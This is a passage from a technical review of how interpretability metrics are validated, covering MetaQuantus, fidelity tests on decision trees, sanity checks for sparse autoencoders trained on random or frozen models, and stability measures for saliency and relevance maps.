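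| Faithfulness Correlation | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Same scores every time | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Pure noise (expected) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

To check their framework, Hedström and colleagues built the metric that always returns the same scores. It fails both reactivity criteria, as they intended, which they take as a sign that the framework works. But its average of 0.50 is higher than Faithfulness Correlation's. The row for pure noise follows from the definitions, since a random ranking of three methods keeps each rank a third of the time. Faithfulness Correlation is close to pure noise on every criterion in the table, but not on every dataset, since its score reactivity on handwritten digits was about 0.9.

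A combined score should therefore be compared with about 0.5, not 0, and the four separate numbers are more useful to readers. For instance, the ranking Complexity produces never changed after minor perturbations, yet Complexity has the worst score stability in this table, probably because its scores all shifted by a tiny but consistent amount.

Disruption also may not produce worse explanations. The explanation method runs again on the disrupted image or network, and its new explanation may be faithful to the network's new behaviour. A good faithfulness metric should not lower its score in that case. MetaQuantus is therefore a weaker known-groups test than one that keeps the model fixed and damages only the explanation. Hedström and colleagues accept that their assumption will not always hold and don't expect rank reactivity to reach 1.

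### Whether metrics in one category converge

Hedström and colleagues also used the framework to test whether metrics in the same category measure the same thing. Earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues and by Gevaert and colleagues had correlated the metrics' scores and found little agreement, particularly among faithfulness metrics. Hedström and colleagues instead correlated the metrics' results on the four criteria and found higher correlations within categories than between them.

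This is consistent with the earlier result, because two metrics can be equally stable and equally reactive and still rank explanation methods in opposite orders. In the paper's opening example, one of Faithfulness Correlation and Pixel-Flipping ranks the plain gradient best of three methods, and the other ranks it worst. Each correlation is also based on only four numbers, and the results varied greatly within each group. The analysis shows at most that metrics in a category behave alike under perturbation.

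### Models whose structure is known

Another way to obtain a known answer is to explain a model that people can read. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, trained decision trees on synthetic images of circles, squares and crosses. A decision tree reaches its prediction through a series of yes-or-no tests on single pixels, so the pixels tested along the way are the ones it used. The researchers scored this "perfect" explanation on 2,000 images with a plain black background and 2,000 with textured backgrounds:

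| Metric | Perfect score | Plain | Textured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.787 | 0.298 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 1 | 0.775 | 0.487 |
| Region Perturbation | 1 | 0.219 | 0.233 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

Faithfulness Estimate correlates the relevance of each region with the effect of changing that region alone. Region Perturbation is the AOPC deletion curve. Infidelity is the squared difference between the change in output that the explanation implies and the actual change.

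Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none of the metrics is reliable, but a low score here may not mean the metric is unreliable. As Edin and colleagues showed for AOPC, the highest attainable score depends on the model and can be far below 1, so 0.219 might be close to the best possible. The explanation could also be inaccurate, because the tree shows which pixels it tested but not how much each one mattered. The researchers set those weights using a measure of how well each test separated the training data, and any error in them will lower the score on a metric that correlates relevance with changes in output.

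The comparison between backgrounds is more informative. Black patches look natural on a black background but not on a textured one, so the fall in both correlation metrics fits the old objection that deletion produces unfamiliar images. The paper reports that all four metrics did significantly worse on textured images, although Region Perturbation rose slightly. Since the study scored only one explanation per image, it can't show whether the metrics would have scored that explanation above a worse one.

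### Damaging an explanation by degrees

A graded test is more demanding than a comparison with random scores. *F-Fidelity* (2024) adds increasing amounts of random disturbance to one explanation method, so the correct order of the resulting versions is known. It scores each metric by the rank correlation between the metric's order and the correct one.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, ran a similar test for models that predict from tables of data. They also proposed a metric, which adds up the effects that an explanation attributes to the features and measures how well the sum reproduces the model's predictions on unseen data. The average *R*² was 0.798 for intact SHAP explanations. After they shuffled the effects among the feature values, it fell to −0.416, which is worse than always predicting the average.

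They then damaged explanations to known degrees and tested six metrics, including their own. Faithfulness Correlation ranked the less damaged explanation above the more damaged one 98.0 per cent of the time, and Max-Sensitivity did so 95.8 per cent of the time. Infidelity failed on shuffled explanations, while the complexity and sparseness metrics ranked damaged explanations above intact ones. These last two metrics measure only how the relevance is distributed, without using the model, so they can't distinguish a true explanation from a false one.

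The kind of damage researchers choose affects the result. Faithfulness Correlation did very well here and badly in MetaQuantus, but the two tests used different data, models and types of disturbance. Selbæk and Hammer's own metric adds up the same effects that they damaged, so it was almost certain to detect the damage.

### Why beating a bad explanation is not enough

Selbæk and Hammer also compared how the metrics rank four intact methods: SHAP, LIME and two kinds of plot that show how predictions change with one feature. The average rank correlation with their own metric was 0.452 for Faithfulness Correlation and 0.035 for Max-Sensitivity. Max-Sensitivity and their metric both detect damage reliably, but their rankings of the intact methods are almost uncorrelated. Their metric isn't ground truth, so these correlations don't show which ranking is wrong.

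One reason is that good methods are closer together. If the difference between two scores varies normally from text to text, a diagnosticity of 0.767 means that the average gap between a real explanation and a random one is 0.73 standard deviations of that difference. If two good methods are only a tenth as far apart and the variation is the same, the better one will score better on 53 per cent of texts. It would take about 500 texts for the average score to favour the better method 95 per cent of the time.

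Testing on more texts will not correct a metric's bias towards one kind of explanation. *Back to the Baseline* describes a dependence on replacement pixels. This bias could reverse the ranking of two good methods while still placing both far above random scores. Shanklin and colleagues study conflicts between metrics, and Chan and colleagues found one for the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Of four explanations of the CNN's prediction, sufficiency ranks LIME's last and word omission's first, whereas the fraction-of-tokens flip ranks LIME's first and word omission's last. With the same network on film-review sentences, sufficiency ranks explanations above random scores 72 per cent of the time, and the fraction-of-tokens flip does so 64 per cent of the time.

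Some bad explanations are also harder to detect than random scores. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd heatmap that outscores leading methods on existing faithfulness metrics. A metric can rate random scores poorly and still give a high rating to an explanation built to exploit it.

Failing a known-groups test is therefore much more informative than passing one, provided that the labels are right and the failures aren't ties. To show that a metric can rank good methods, researchers need pairs of good explanations with a known order. Selbæk and Hammer provide one such pair. They prove that when a model's features are independent, adding up its partial dependence plots, which show the average prediction at each value of a feature, gives the best possible additive summary of the model. SHAP should therefore do no better. On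 all five synthetic datasets with independent features, SHAP did slightly worse, by an average of 0.005 in *R*². This result shows that the metric is precise enough to detect a very small difference. It doesn't show whether *R*² is the right measure of a good explanation, because the metric measures *R*² and "best possible" in the proof also means the highest *R*².

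## Controls with untrained models, random features and missing explanations

A metric that ranks a real explanation above a damaged one may still give high scores when there is nothing to explain. Researchers check for this with null controls, which are cases with nothing to find, so a sound metric should give them low scores. If an SAE has an autointerpretability score of 0.85 and the control has 0.80, only the 0.05 difference can be evidence of whatever the control lacks.

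Controls for SAEs differ in what they remove:

| Control | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | Everything the model learned | The text, the model's architecture and the SAE's training |
| Random SAE components | Part of what the SAE learned | The trained model and the rest of the SAE |
| Blank or shuffled description | The content of the description | The passages and the way the pipeline selects and marks them |

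A high score on a control has several possible causes, which are easy to confuse. The metric may give high scores to almost anything. The method may learn so little that removing its learning hardly changes the score. Or the control may contain real structure that the metric correctly detects.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

Adebayo and colleagues introduced random networks as a control for saliency maps in 2018. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the idea to SAEs. They used language models from the Pythia family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on several versions of each:

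- the ordinary trained model
- the model at step 0, with its original weights before any training
- a model with new random weights that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input
- a noise control, which is the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of the embedding every time a token occurs, so that "cat" never looks the same twice

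Llama-3.1-70B described 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. The score was the probability that a correctly marked example gets a higher rating than a wrongly marked one, so chance is 0.5. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while the noise control scored close to chance. The random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, but the gap between trained and random versions was smaller for larger models. The trained and random versions were also much closer to each other in reconstruction accuracy than either was to the noise control.

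These results don't show that the scores are equal. Heap and colleagues plotted the scores as curves and repeated the experiment with several random seeds only for the smallest model. If scores varied between features with a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference between two averages, each over 100 features, would have a standard error of about 0.02, and a real gap of 0.03 would usually go undetected in a single layer. But even with a gap that small, the metric would provide little evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned.

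Earlier work had found clearer differences between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that autointerpretability scores separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones, and SAEs extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because its concepts are sparse. The rarity of a word such as "serendipitous" goes with its specific meaning, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

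### What the random features respond to

Many features of the random models respond to a single token. One is active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but the explainer wrongly described it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Another is active on "tasks", and the description "nouns for tasks and responsibilities" is close enough to predict its activity well.

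To measure how narrowly a feature responds, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of its activation over tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation in its most strongly activating passages that falls on token *t*. A feature that is active only on "tasks" has an entropy of 0. With logarithms to base 2, a feature that divides its activation equally among four tokens has an entropy of 2, and one that divides it equally among 16 has an entropy of 4.

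Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but not in the random ones, where it was generally lower. In the random versions of Pythia-6.9B, features with higher entropy tended to have lower autointerpretability scores. The trained model also had features with both high entropy and high scores. These features responded to many different tokens, and the explainer could still identify what those tokens had in common. The SAEs on the trained model had therefore found a kind of feature that the SAEs on the random models had not, but this difference was not visible in the average score.

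Entropy cannot replace the autointerpretability score, because the noise control has the highest entropy. A feature that responds to tokens without any pattern spreads its activation widely, as an abstract feature does. Only the combination of high entropy and a good description indicates an abstract feature.

### Why a random network yields describable features

Heap and colleagues offer two hypotheses. One is that the text already has sparse structure, which a random network passes on. Suppose each input vector is *x* = *Dz* + *e*, where *z* is a long list of features of which few are active, the columns of *D* are their directions and *e* is a little noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix *W* gives

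$$Wx = (WD)z + We$$

Multiplying by *W* changes the directions to *WD* but leaves the sparse list *z* unchanged, so an SAE can still be trained to recover *z*. This derivation covers only matrix multiplication, and real networks also contain nonlinear steps.

The other hypothesis is that random networks create sparse structure themselves. To test this, Heap and colleagues generated data from 512 known features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and passed it through a random two-layer network. SAEs could represent the original data much more sparsely than Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation. After both had passed through the network, the difference was small, because the noise had become nearly as easy to represent sparsely. They leave open which hypothesis matters more in transformers.

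Their noise control favours the first. If sparsity created by the network were enough, some features in that control should also have been describable, but the scores were near chance. The comparison isn't perfect, since the network in the noise control has trained weights. Still, a description can succeed only if the feature responds consistently to something in the text, and a random network with fixed embeddings preserves information about which token it received.

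### SAEBench's own comparison

Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test with their benchmark. They trained SAEs with about 16,000 features on layer 10 of the final Pythia-1B model and of the step-0 model, which has random weights, using 100 million tokens for each. Probes that read the model's activations directly, without an SAE, were 94 per cent accurate on the trained model and 84 per cent on the random one. If chance is 50 per cent, probes on the random model achieved about three-quarters of the trained model's advantage over chance.

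SAEs trained on the trained model did significantly better on sparse probing and SCR than those trained on the random model. On the random model, probing SAE features worked about as well as, or worse than, probing the activations directly. Autointerpretability was only slightly higher for the trained model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that part of the difference from the earlier study comes from using detection instead of fuzzing, but Heap and colleagues also tried detection and found the versions similar.

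TPP was higher for the random model. Karvonen and colleagues advise against reading this as a flaw in the metric, because TPP measures changes in probe accuracy within one model, and probes on the random model start from a lower accuracy. But a lower start should by itself reduce TPP, because a probe that starts at 84 per cent can lose at most 34 points before it reaches chance, compared with 44 for one that starts at 94. It could still raise TPP if many texts lie close to the weaker probe's decision boundary, so that removing a few features changes their classification. Alternatively, the random model's probes may rely on a few words that strongly indicate the class, and the features for those words may be easy to remove without affecting other classes.

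Their broader reply is that researchers designed these metrics to compare SAEs trained on the same model. This is a good defence of the rankings, because if single-token features add about 0.7 to the score of every SAE on a model, they don't change which SAE comes first. But it doesn't justify treating a score of 0.85 as evidence that an SAE has recovered the model's computations. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter similarly summarised the replies of Karvonen and other researchers as saying that the results are valid but the autointerpretability pipeline partly explains them.

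### Freezing part of the SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid the objection about different models by keeping one trained model and restricting what the SAE can learn. They trained three kinds of baseline:

- a frozen decoder, with random feature directions that never change
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points
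- a frozen encoder, in which only the activation thresholds and the decoder can learn

The soft-frozen version is based on the observation that, after 5 per cent of the steps in ordinary training, most of an SAE's decoder directions had barely moved. The SAE already explained 80 per cent of the variance in the activations at that point, compared with 86 per cent at the end.

These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds:

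| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, 1 feature | Sparse probing, 5 features | RAVEL disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

In one run with 200 features per SAE, the mean autointerpretability score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one (0.87 in the abstract). With a frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of features scored above 0.7.

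Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, citing scores of 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. But the two baseline scores come from different baselines. The frozen decoder scores 0.69 on probing but only 0.554 on RAVEL, while the soft-frozen decoder scores 0.73 on RAVEL but only 0.659 on probing.

The gaps also look small partly because the baseline scores are above zero. Karvonen and colleagues got 0.65 at the same layer by probing the model's activation channels without an SAE. Compared with that baseline, the fully trained SAE gains 0.07, the frozen decoder 0.04 and the soft-frozen decoder 0.01, while the frozen encoder does slightly worse than using no SAE. On RAVEL, an edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5, so the frozen decoder achieves only a quarter of the trained SAE's gain on that metric.

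Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the best baseline scored between 0.2 and 9.5 per cent below the trained SAE on probing with one feature, and between 2.7 per cent below and 2.3 per cent above it on RAVEL. The RAVEL results outside layer 12 of Gemma are not very informative, because the fully trained SAEs there scored only 0.51 to 0.53 and so had hardly any advantage for a baseline to match.

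The significance tests don't support the word "match" either. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for RAVEL. Nearly a third of the probing and RAVEL comparisons (19 of 60) show no significant gap, though the paper reports roughly a quarter. Six of the ten nonsignificant RAVEL results are for the soft-frozen decoder, one for each combination of layer and architecture. With three seeds and the variation seen at layer 12 of Gemma, a gap below about 0.08 would not have been significant, so these SAEs may differ more than the averages suggest.

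### How random the baselines are

The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest baseline on RAVEL and autointerpretability, and also the least random. Let *w* be a decoder vector's random starting direction and *f* a feature direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. The constraint allows the vector

$$d = 0.8w + 0.6f$$

which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and 0.6 with the feature. The activations have 2,304 dimensions, where even the closest of the SAE's 73,728 random starting vectors would typically have a similarity of only about 0.09 with a given feature. A soft-frozen decoder can therefore learn a great deal. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature direction has practically no chance of lying within the permitted distance of any starting vector. This shows that the decoder cannot match the feature exactly, but not that it must ignore the feature.

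When the constraint was tightened to a minimum similarity of 0.95, the RAVEL score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637. Even with this limit, a vector can have a similarity of 0.31 with a feature.

The two decoder baselines are also poor controls for probing and autointerpretability. Chanin's shuffled decoder showed that these metrics depend only on the encoder, which trained freely in both baselines. Only the frozen encoder removes the relevant learning, and it lowered both scores, autointerpretability by a large amount.

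Some features of a frozen encoder will also carry information about a given concept, because each feature is a random direction in the activations of a trained model. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the probing scores to tens of thousands of features, some of which correlate with a concept by chance. Chance does determine which random direction is useful, but SAEBench measures accuracy on held-out texts, so the information in that direction is real.

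*Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) compared a trained SAE with two baselines on a metric based on ablating SAE features. The trained SAE scored 2.10 times as high as an untrained one, but only 1.19 times as high as one with a soft-frozen decoder. Dividing the two ratios suggests that the soft-frozen SAE scored about 1.8 times as high as the untrained one, so it had learned most of what raises the score on this metric. The paper attributes most of the advantage to the encoder. It also found that the size of the remaining gap depends on how tightly the decoder is frozen, so a single baseline of this kind can't show how much an SAE has learned.

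### Leaving the explanation blank

A control can also keep the SAE intact and remove the description. Chen trained a small text encoder to predict which tokens activate a feature, given a description and a passage. The training data were the short passages that Neuronpedia stores for 360 features of GPT-2 small, and the test used 100 other features. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations:

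| Description in training | Description in testing | Score | Share of full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 0.526 | 100% |
| Blank | Blank | 0.438 | 83% |
| Correct | Another feature's | about 0.16 | 31% |
| Correct | Blank | about 0.06 | 12% |

A scorer that was never given a description kept 83 per cent of the score. It could learn that activity usually peaks in the middle of the passage, and perhaps which kinds of word tend to activate features. Across 500 features, predicting activity only on the middle token gives a correlation of 0.732, higher than the trained scorer achieved with the correct description.

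The lower rows do not contradict this, because they measure how much this particular scorer relied on the description, while the 83 per cent measures how much of the score is available without it. A scorer trained with descriptions comes to depend on them, so a wrong one misleads it and a blank one is unlike anything in its training. Chen had decided in advance that the scorer should keep at least half its score when the description was blanked only at the test. It kept 12 per cent and so did not meet the criterion.

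The usual scorers are language models that have not been trained on these passages and have less opportunity to learn where the peak lies. Chen also tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with fixed options. On the stored passages, Jev's score fell to only 6 per cent of its original value when it was given another feature's description. On longer passages cut at random positions, where the peak could be anywhere, Jev scored 0.331 with the right description and 0.013 with a wrong one. The small trained scorer's score fell to 0.193 on these longer passages because much of what it had learned no longer applied.

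The older data in OpenAI's 2023 release allows a similar shortcut because it lists each neuron's five most strongly activating passages first. Predicting activity throughout those five passages and nowhere else scores 0.227 on a sample of 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4 could not have used this shortcut because it did not see the order, but 0.160 is not a high score for this test.

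It is less certain whether shortcuts change the ranking of features. For 49 features, Jev's scores on the stored passages had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on the randomly cut ones, and 0.51 with the scores of the middle-token rule. Chen concludes that harm to the ranking is "not shown". But the test could miss a moderate distortion, because when Chen mixed the two influences artificially, it detected harm only when the passage layout had a weight of at least 0.6.

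### Which observation would decide

Two further scores can separate the possible causes of a high score on a control. One is the score of an emptied control, from which the researcher has also removed whatever structure the original control might still contain. The other is the score of features known to be good. Here are some invented results:

| Cause | Emptied control | Control | Trained SAE | Known good features |
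|---|---|---|---|---|
| The metric responds to nothing | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| The control has structure, and the metric rewards nothing more | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| The control has structure, and the SAE adds little to it | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

For autointerpretability, the noise control of Heap and colleagues is an emptied control, because it removes the consistent link between tokens and vectors. It scores near chance, which rules out the first row. The second row fits best, because the trained model's abstract features show that the SAEs had learned something more. A perfectly described single-token feature gets the maximum score, so an abstract feature cannot score higher. The metric gives high scores to features that are easy to describe, and random networks have many of them.

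RAVEL is closer to the third row. An edit with no effect scores about 0.5. The fully trained SAE scores 0.72, and a supervised method that Karvonen and colleagues trained directly on the task scores 0.87, so the metric can give better representations a higher score than the SAE's. The soft-frozen decoder scores 0.73, which suggests that moving the directions further from their random starting points adds little on this task. The frozen decoder scores only 0.55, which shows that moving them some of the way matters.

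Synthetic data, where the true features are known, give more direct evidence that SAEs can learn little. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, some active far more often than others. Three of the four SAE architectures recovered 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent, while explaining about 71 per cent of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent at a similar explained variance. Explained variance therefore did not show how little the other three had learned, and much of their failure came from the particular SAE and not from the data.

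For autointerpretability on real models, the most useful next test would use non-activating passages that contain the same tokens as the activating ones. Non-activating passages usually come from random text, so recognising one word is often enough to tell the two kinds apart. A feature that responds to every "Stark" has no non-activating passages containing that token, and counting such features would show how much of an SAE consists of token detectors. On the remaining features, a trained model should score well above a random one. If it doesn't, either the SAE's features capture little beyond individual words or the explainer cannot describe what they capture, and people could check a sample of the features by hand to see which.

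## What stability and agreement metrics can and cannot separate

Stability and agreement metrics compare explanations with one another, not with the model's behaviour. They don't require ground truth or deleting parts of the input, so researchers can apply them to almost any explanation method. But a method can score well on them without using the model at all.

### Small changes to the input

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define max-sensitivity as the largest change in the explanation Φ when the input *x* moves by at most *r*:

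$$\text{SENS}_{\max} = \max_{\|y-x\| \le r} \|\Phi(f,y) - \Phi(f,x)\|$$

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide the change by the distance the input moved, which gives the local Lipschitz estimate:

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|y-x\| \le r} \frac{\|\Phi(f,y) - \Phi(f,x)\|}{\|y-x\|}$$

Lower values of max-sensitivity and the Lipschitz estimate both mean a more stable explanation. Suppose the radius *r* is 0.1 and an input has only two neighbours within it. One is 0.10 away and changes the explanation by 0.14. The other is 0.02 away and changes it by 0.06. Max-sensitivity is the larger change, 0.14, while the Lipschitz estimate is the larger ratio of change to distance, 0.06/0.02 = 3.

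Both measures depend on the scale of the explanation. Halving every relevance value halves both scores without changing which pixels look important. Both also depend on how thoroughly the researcher searches for the worst neighbour. *DocXEval* tries a fixed number of random perturbations, which can only underestimate the maximum. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 200 evaluations per search for most methods but 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. A shorter search tends to find a smaller maximum, so this should have made LIME look more stable than it is, but LIME was still the method most affected by small changes to handwritten digits.

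### Perfect scores without an explanation

A constant heatmap scores 0, the best possible score, on both measures, as Yeh and colleagues acknowledge. An edge detector can also score well, because a barely visible change to a photograph hardly moves its outlines. Retraining the network doesn't change the edge detector's output at all.

Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method, behaves much like an edge detector, as Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, recall from earlier sanity checks. Yeh and colleagues included it in their tests on ImageNet photographs. They also tried smoothing, which averages a method's explanations over noisy copies of the input, and an explanation called Square, which they built to minimise infidelity:

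| Method | Max-sensitivity | After smoothing | Infidelity | After smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 1.09 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Square | 1.33 | – | 0.04 | – |

Smoothed Guided Backpropagation is the most stable entry. Square is the least stable and has the lowest infidelity, though it was bound to do well on infidelity because it minimises it. On handwritten digits Square was also the most stable, so there is no fixed trade-off between stability and fidelity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* likewise concludes that the two are not strictly opposed. But smoothing cut max-sensitivity on ImageNet by about half or more, while infidelity hardly changed. Averaging over ever wider neighbourhoods would eventually give nearly the same map for every input.

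Coarse maps have a similar advantage. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) compared explanations of original and altered images for four methods, four networks and three datasets. Its score averages structural similarity, rank correlation and the overlap of the 100 highest values. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM scored 0.722, Integrated Gradients 0.457, GradientSHAP 0.429 and LIME 0.332, and Grad-CAM came first in all 12 combinations of network and dataset. The score separates methods very consistently, but it probably reflects resolution, because Grad-CAM computes a 7-by-7 map and enlarges it to 224 by 224, which hides small changes. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest this explanation and warn that a stable method may still highlight irrelevant features.

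Some of the alterations also penalise correct explanations. The test rotates an image by 15 degrees or shifts it by 20 pixels, then compares the heatmaps from before and after pixel by pixel. If the image shows a dog, a heatmap that follows the dog to its new position loses points, while one that always highlights the same spot in the centre loses none.

### Retraining the model

Retraining the same model can also change its explanations. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) showed this for a classifier of French newspaper articles. In *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025) then studied how to measure these changes. They trained the language model CamemBERT 200 times to tell news from opinion, changing only the random seed, and kept 100 models whose accuracies did not differ significantly. They explained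 only texts that all 100 models put in the same class. Their explanation method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), passes the output back through the layers and involves no randomness of its own.

An earlier proposal was a signal-to-noise ratio, with $a_{s,w}$ as the relevance that the model with seed *s* gives to word *w*:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\text{Var}_w(\text{mean}_s\, a_{s,w})}{\text{mean}_w(\text{Var}_s\, a_{s,w})}$$

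This ratio can miss disagreement about which words matter most. Suppose two models give four words the relevances (2, 3, 4, 5) and (0, 1, 2, 3), which rank the words in the same order. Two other models give (2, 1, 4, 3) and (0, 3, 2, 5), which rank them differently. Both pairs have the mean (1, 2, 3, 4) and the same variance for each word, so the ratio is 1.25 for both. The correlation of each explanation with its pair's mean distinguishes the pairs. It is 1 for both models in the first pair, and 0.60 and 0.87 for the models in the second.

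Bogaert and colleagues therefore recommend comparing settings by the average correlation between each explanation and the mean explanation. They also recommend box plots for individual words, because a correlation ignores shifts that affect all words equally. They leave each explanation out of the mean it is compared with, because otherwise each of 100 unrelated explanations would have a correlation of about 0.1 with the mean.

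The metric showed more stable explanations when the researchers trained only the final classifier than when they fine-tuned the whole network. For one 51-word text, they took the seven most relevant words from each explanation. The explanations from the 100 models with only the classifier trained included ten different words in total, while those from the fine-tuned models included most of the text. The study can't show whether the metric separates explanation methods, because it used only LRP.

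A high correlation with the mean can also overstate how well individual models agree. If any two models' explanations have a correlation of ρ, each has a correlation of about √ρ with the mean of many others. A correlation of 0.7 with the mean therefore corresponds to only about 0.49 between two models, which is the relevant figure for someone who has trained just one.

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, used two classes of ten-word sentences, one containing the name "John" and the other a random word in its place. A model recognises the second class by the absence of "John", which LRP cannot highlight. Explanations for this class still had correlations of around 0.7 with their mean, compared with about 0 for random explanations. Relevance tended to collect at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced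 word.

### When instability is a defect

Instability can show that an explanation is wrong. Suppose the correct explanation is the same in two conditions, but a method gives two explanations a distance *d* apart. By the triangle inequality, at least one of them must be wrong by *d*/2 or more. If the correct explanation moves by *t* between the conditions, this lower bound becomes (*d* − *t*)/2. Stability does not show that an explanation is right, because two identical explanations may both be wrong by any amount.

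So the metric is most useful where *t* is known to be small. Loncour and colleagues tested such a case in another experiment, where "John" marks one class and "James" the other. Only the name distinguished the classes, and all 100 models were perfectly accurate. LRP assigned high relevance only to the name and was almost perfectly stable. If another method had highlighted "John" for one model and "yesterday" for the next, its low stability score would have revealed a real fault in the method.

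For ordinary networks, *t* is rarely known. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola show two photographs of a bull mastiff that look the same and that a network classifies with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but the gradient maps are very different. Each map is therefore a poor guide to similar photographs. Both maps are still accurate if the network's gradient really differs between the two photographs, which it may.

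*Meta-evaluating stability measures* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) tested max-sensitivity and a version that averages the changes instead of taking the largest. Both gave perfect scores to exact explanations of a decision tree. The paper then used random noise as the explanations and reports that neither metric identified them as unstable. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, because if the noise is drawn afresh for each input, two maps of 10,000 pixels with a standard deviation of 1 will be about 141 apart. The difficulty may be that max-sensitivity has no upper limit, so no particular value means "completely unstable". It is easier to interpret when comparing explanations on the same scale, and Selbæk and Hammer found that it usually ranked damaged explanations correctly.

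### Telling the sources of instability apart

An explanation may change because the method is random, because the model differs, or because the metric happened to sample different perturbations. Researchers can separate these by changing one thing at a time:

| Varied | Held fixed | Source of any change |
|---|---|---|
| The method's random seed | Model and input | Noise in the method |
| The metric's perturbations | Model, input and the method's seed | Noise in the metric |
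| The training seed | Input, training data and the method's seed | Differences between trained models, as the method shows them |
| The input, slightly | Model and the method's seed | Method and model together |

LIME samples at random, so its explanation of the same image can change between runs. If two runs on the same image differ by 0.05, two runs on images 0.001 apart will differ by about as much, and the Lipschitz estimate will be about 50 even if the model is perfectly smooth. Repeated scoring, which Gevaert and colleagues used on Sensitivity-n, would also measure the noise in a stability metric, as the share of total variance that occurs within images.

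Changing the input is harder to interpret. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that, for smoothed gradients and a variant of LIME, the Lipschitz constant is at most

$$L = \frac{\|\nabla f\|_{\max}}{2\sigma}$$

The numerator is the model's steepest gradient, and σ is the width of the noise the method adds. A steeper model can produce the same instability as a narrower σ.

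Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar try to exclude the model's contribution to instability by keeping only pairs of images with the same predicted class. This is sensible, because an explanation ought to change when the prediction does. But a network can reach the same class from different evidence, so the filter removes only the most obvious changes in the model's behaviour. It also removed most of the data in many conditions. The published retention rates are inconsistent, since the rates by type of alteration imply at most 41 per cent for ImageNet, while the rate in the breakdown by dataset is 63 per cent.

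A better design applies several methods to several models on the same inputs, with repeated runs, and estimates the variance components. Elangovan and Ting show why one method isn't enough. They fine-tuned three networks on chest X-rays and measured how far the highlighted areas before and after fine-tuning overlapped, using only the 2,430 images that every network classified correctly both times:

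| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

Which network is most stable depends on the method, so a researcher could make InceptionV3 look best by reporting only LayerCAM. Only the top two networks swap places, although Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal. ResNet50V2 is last with both methods, and Grad-CAM++ gives a lower value than LayerCAM for all three networks. Fine-tuning also changed the networks, so some of the movement in the heatmaps may correctly reflect those changes.

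### Agreement between methods

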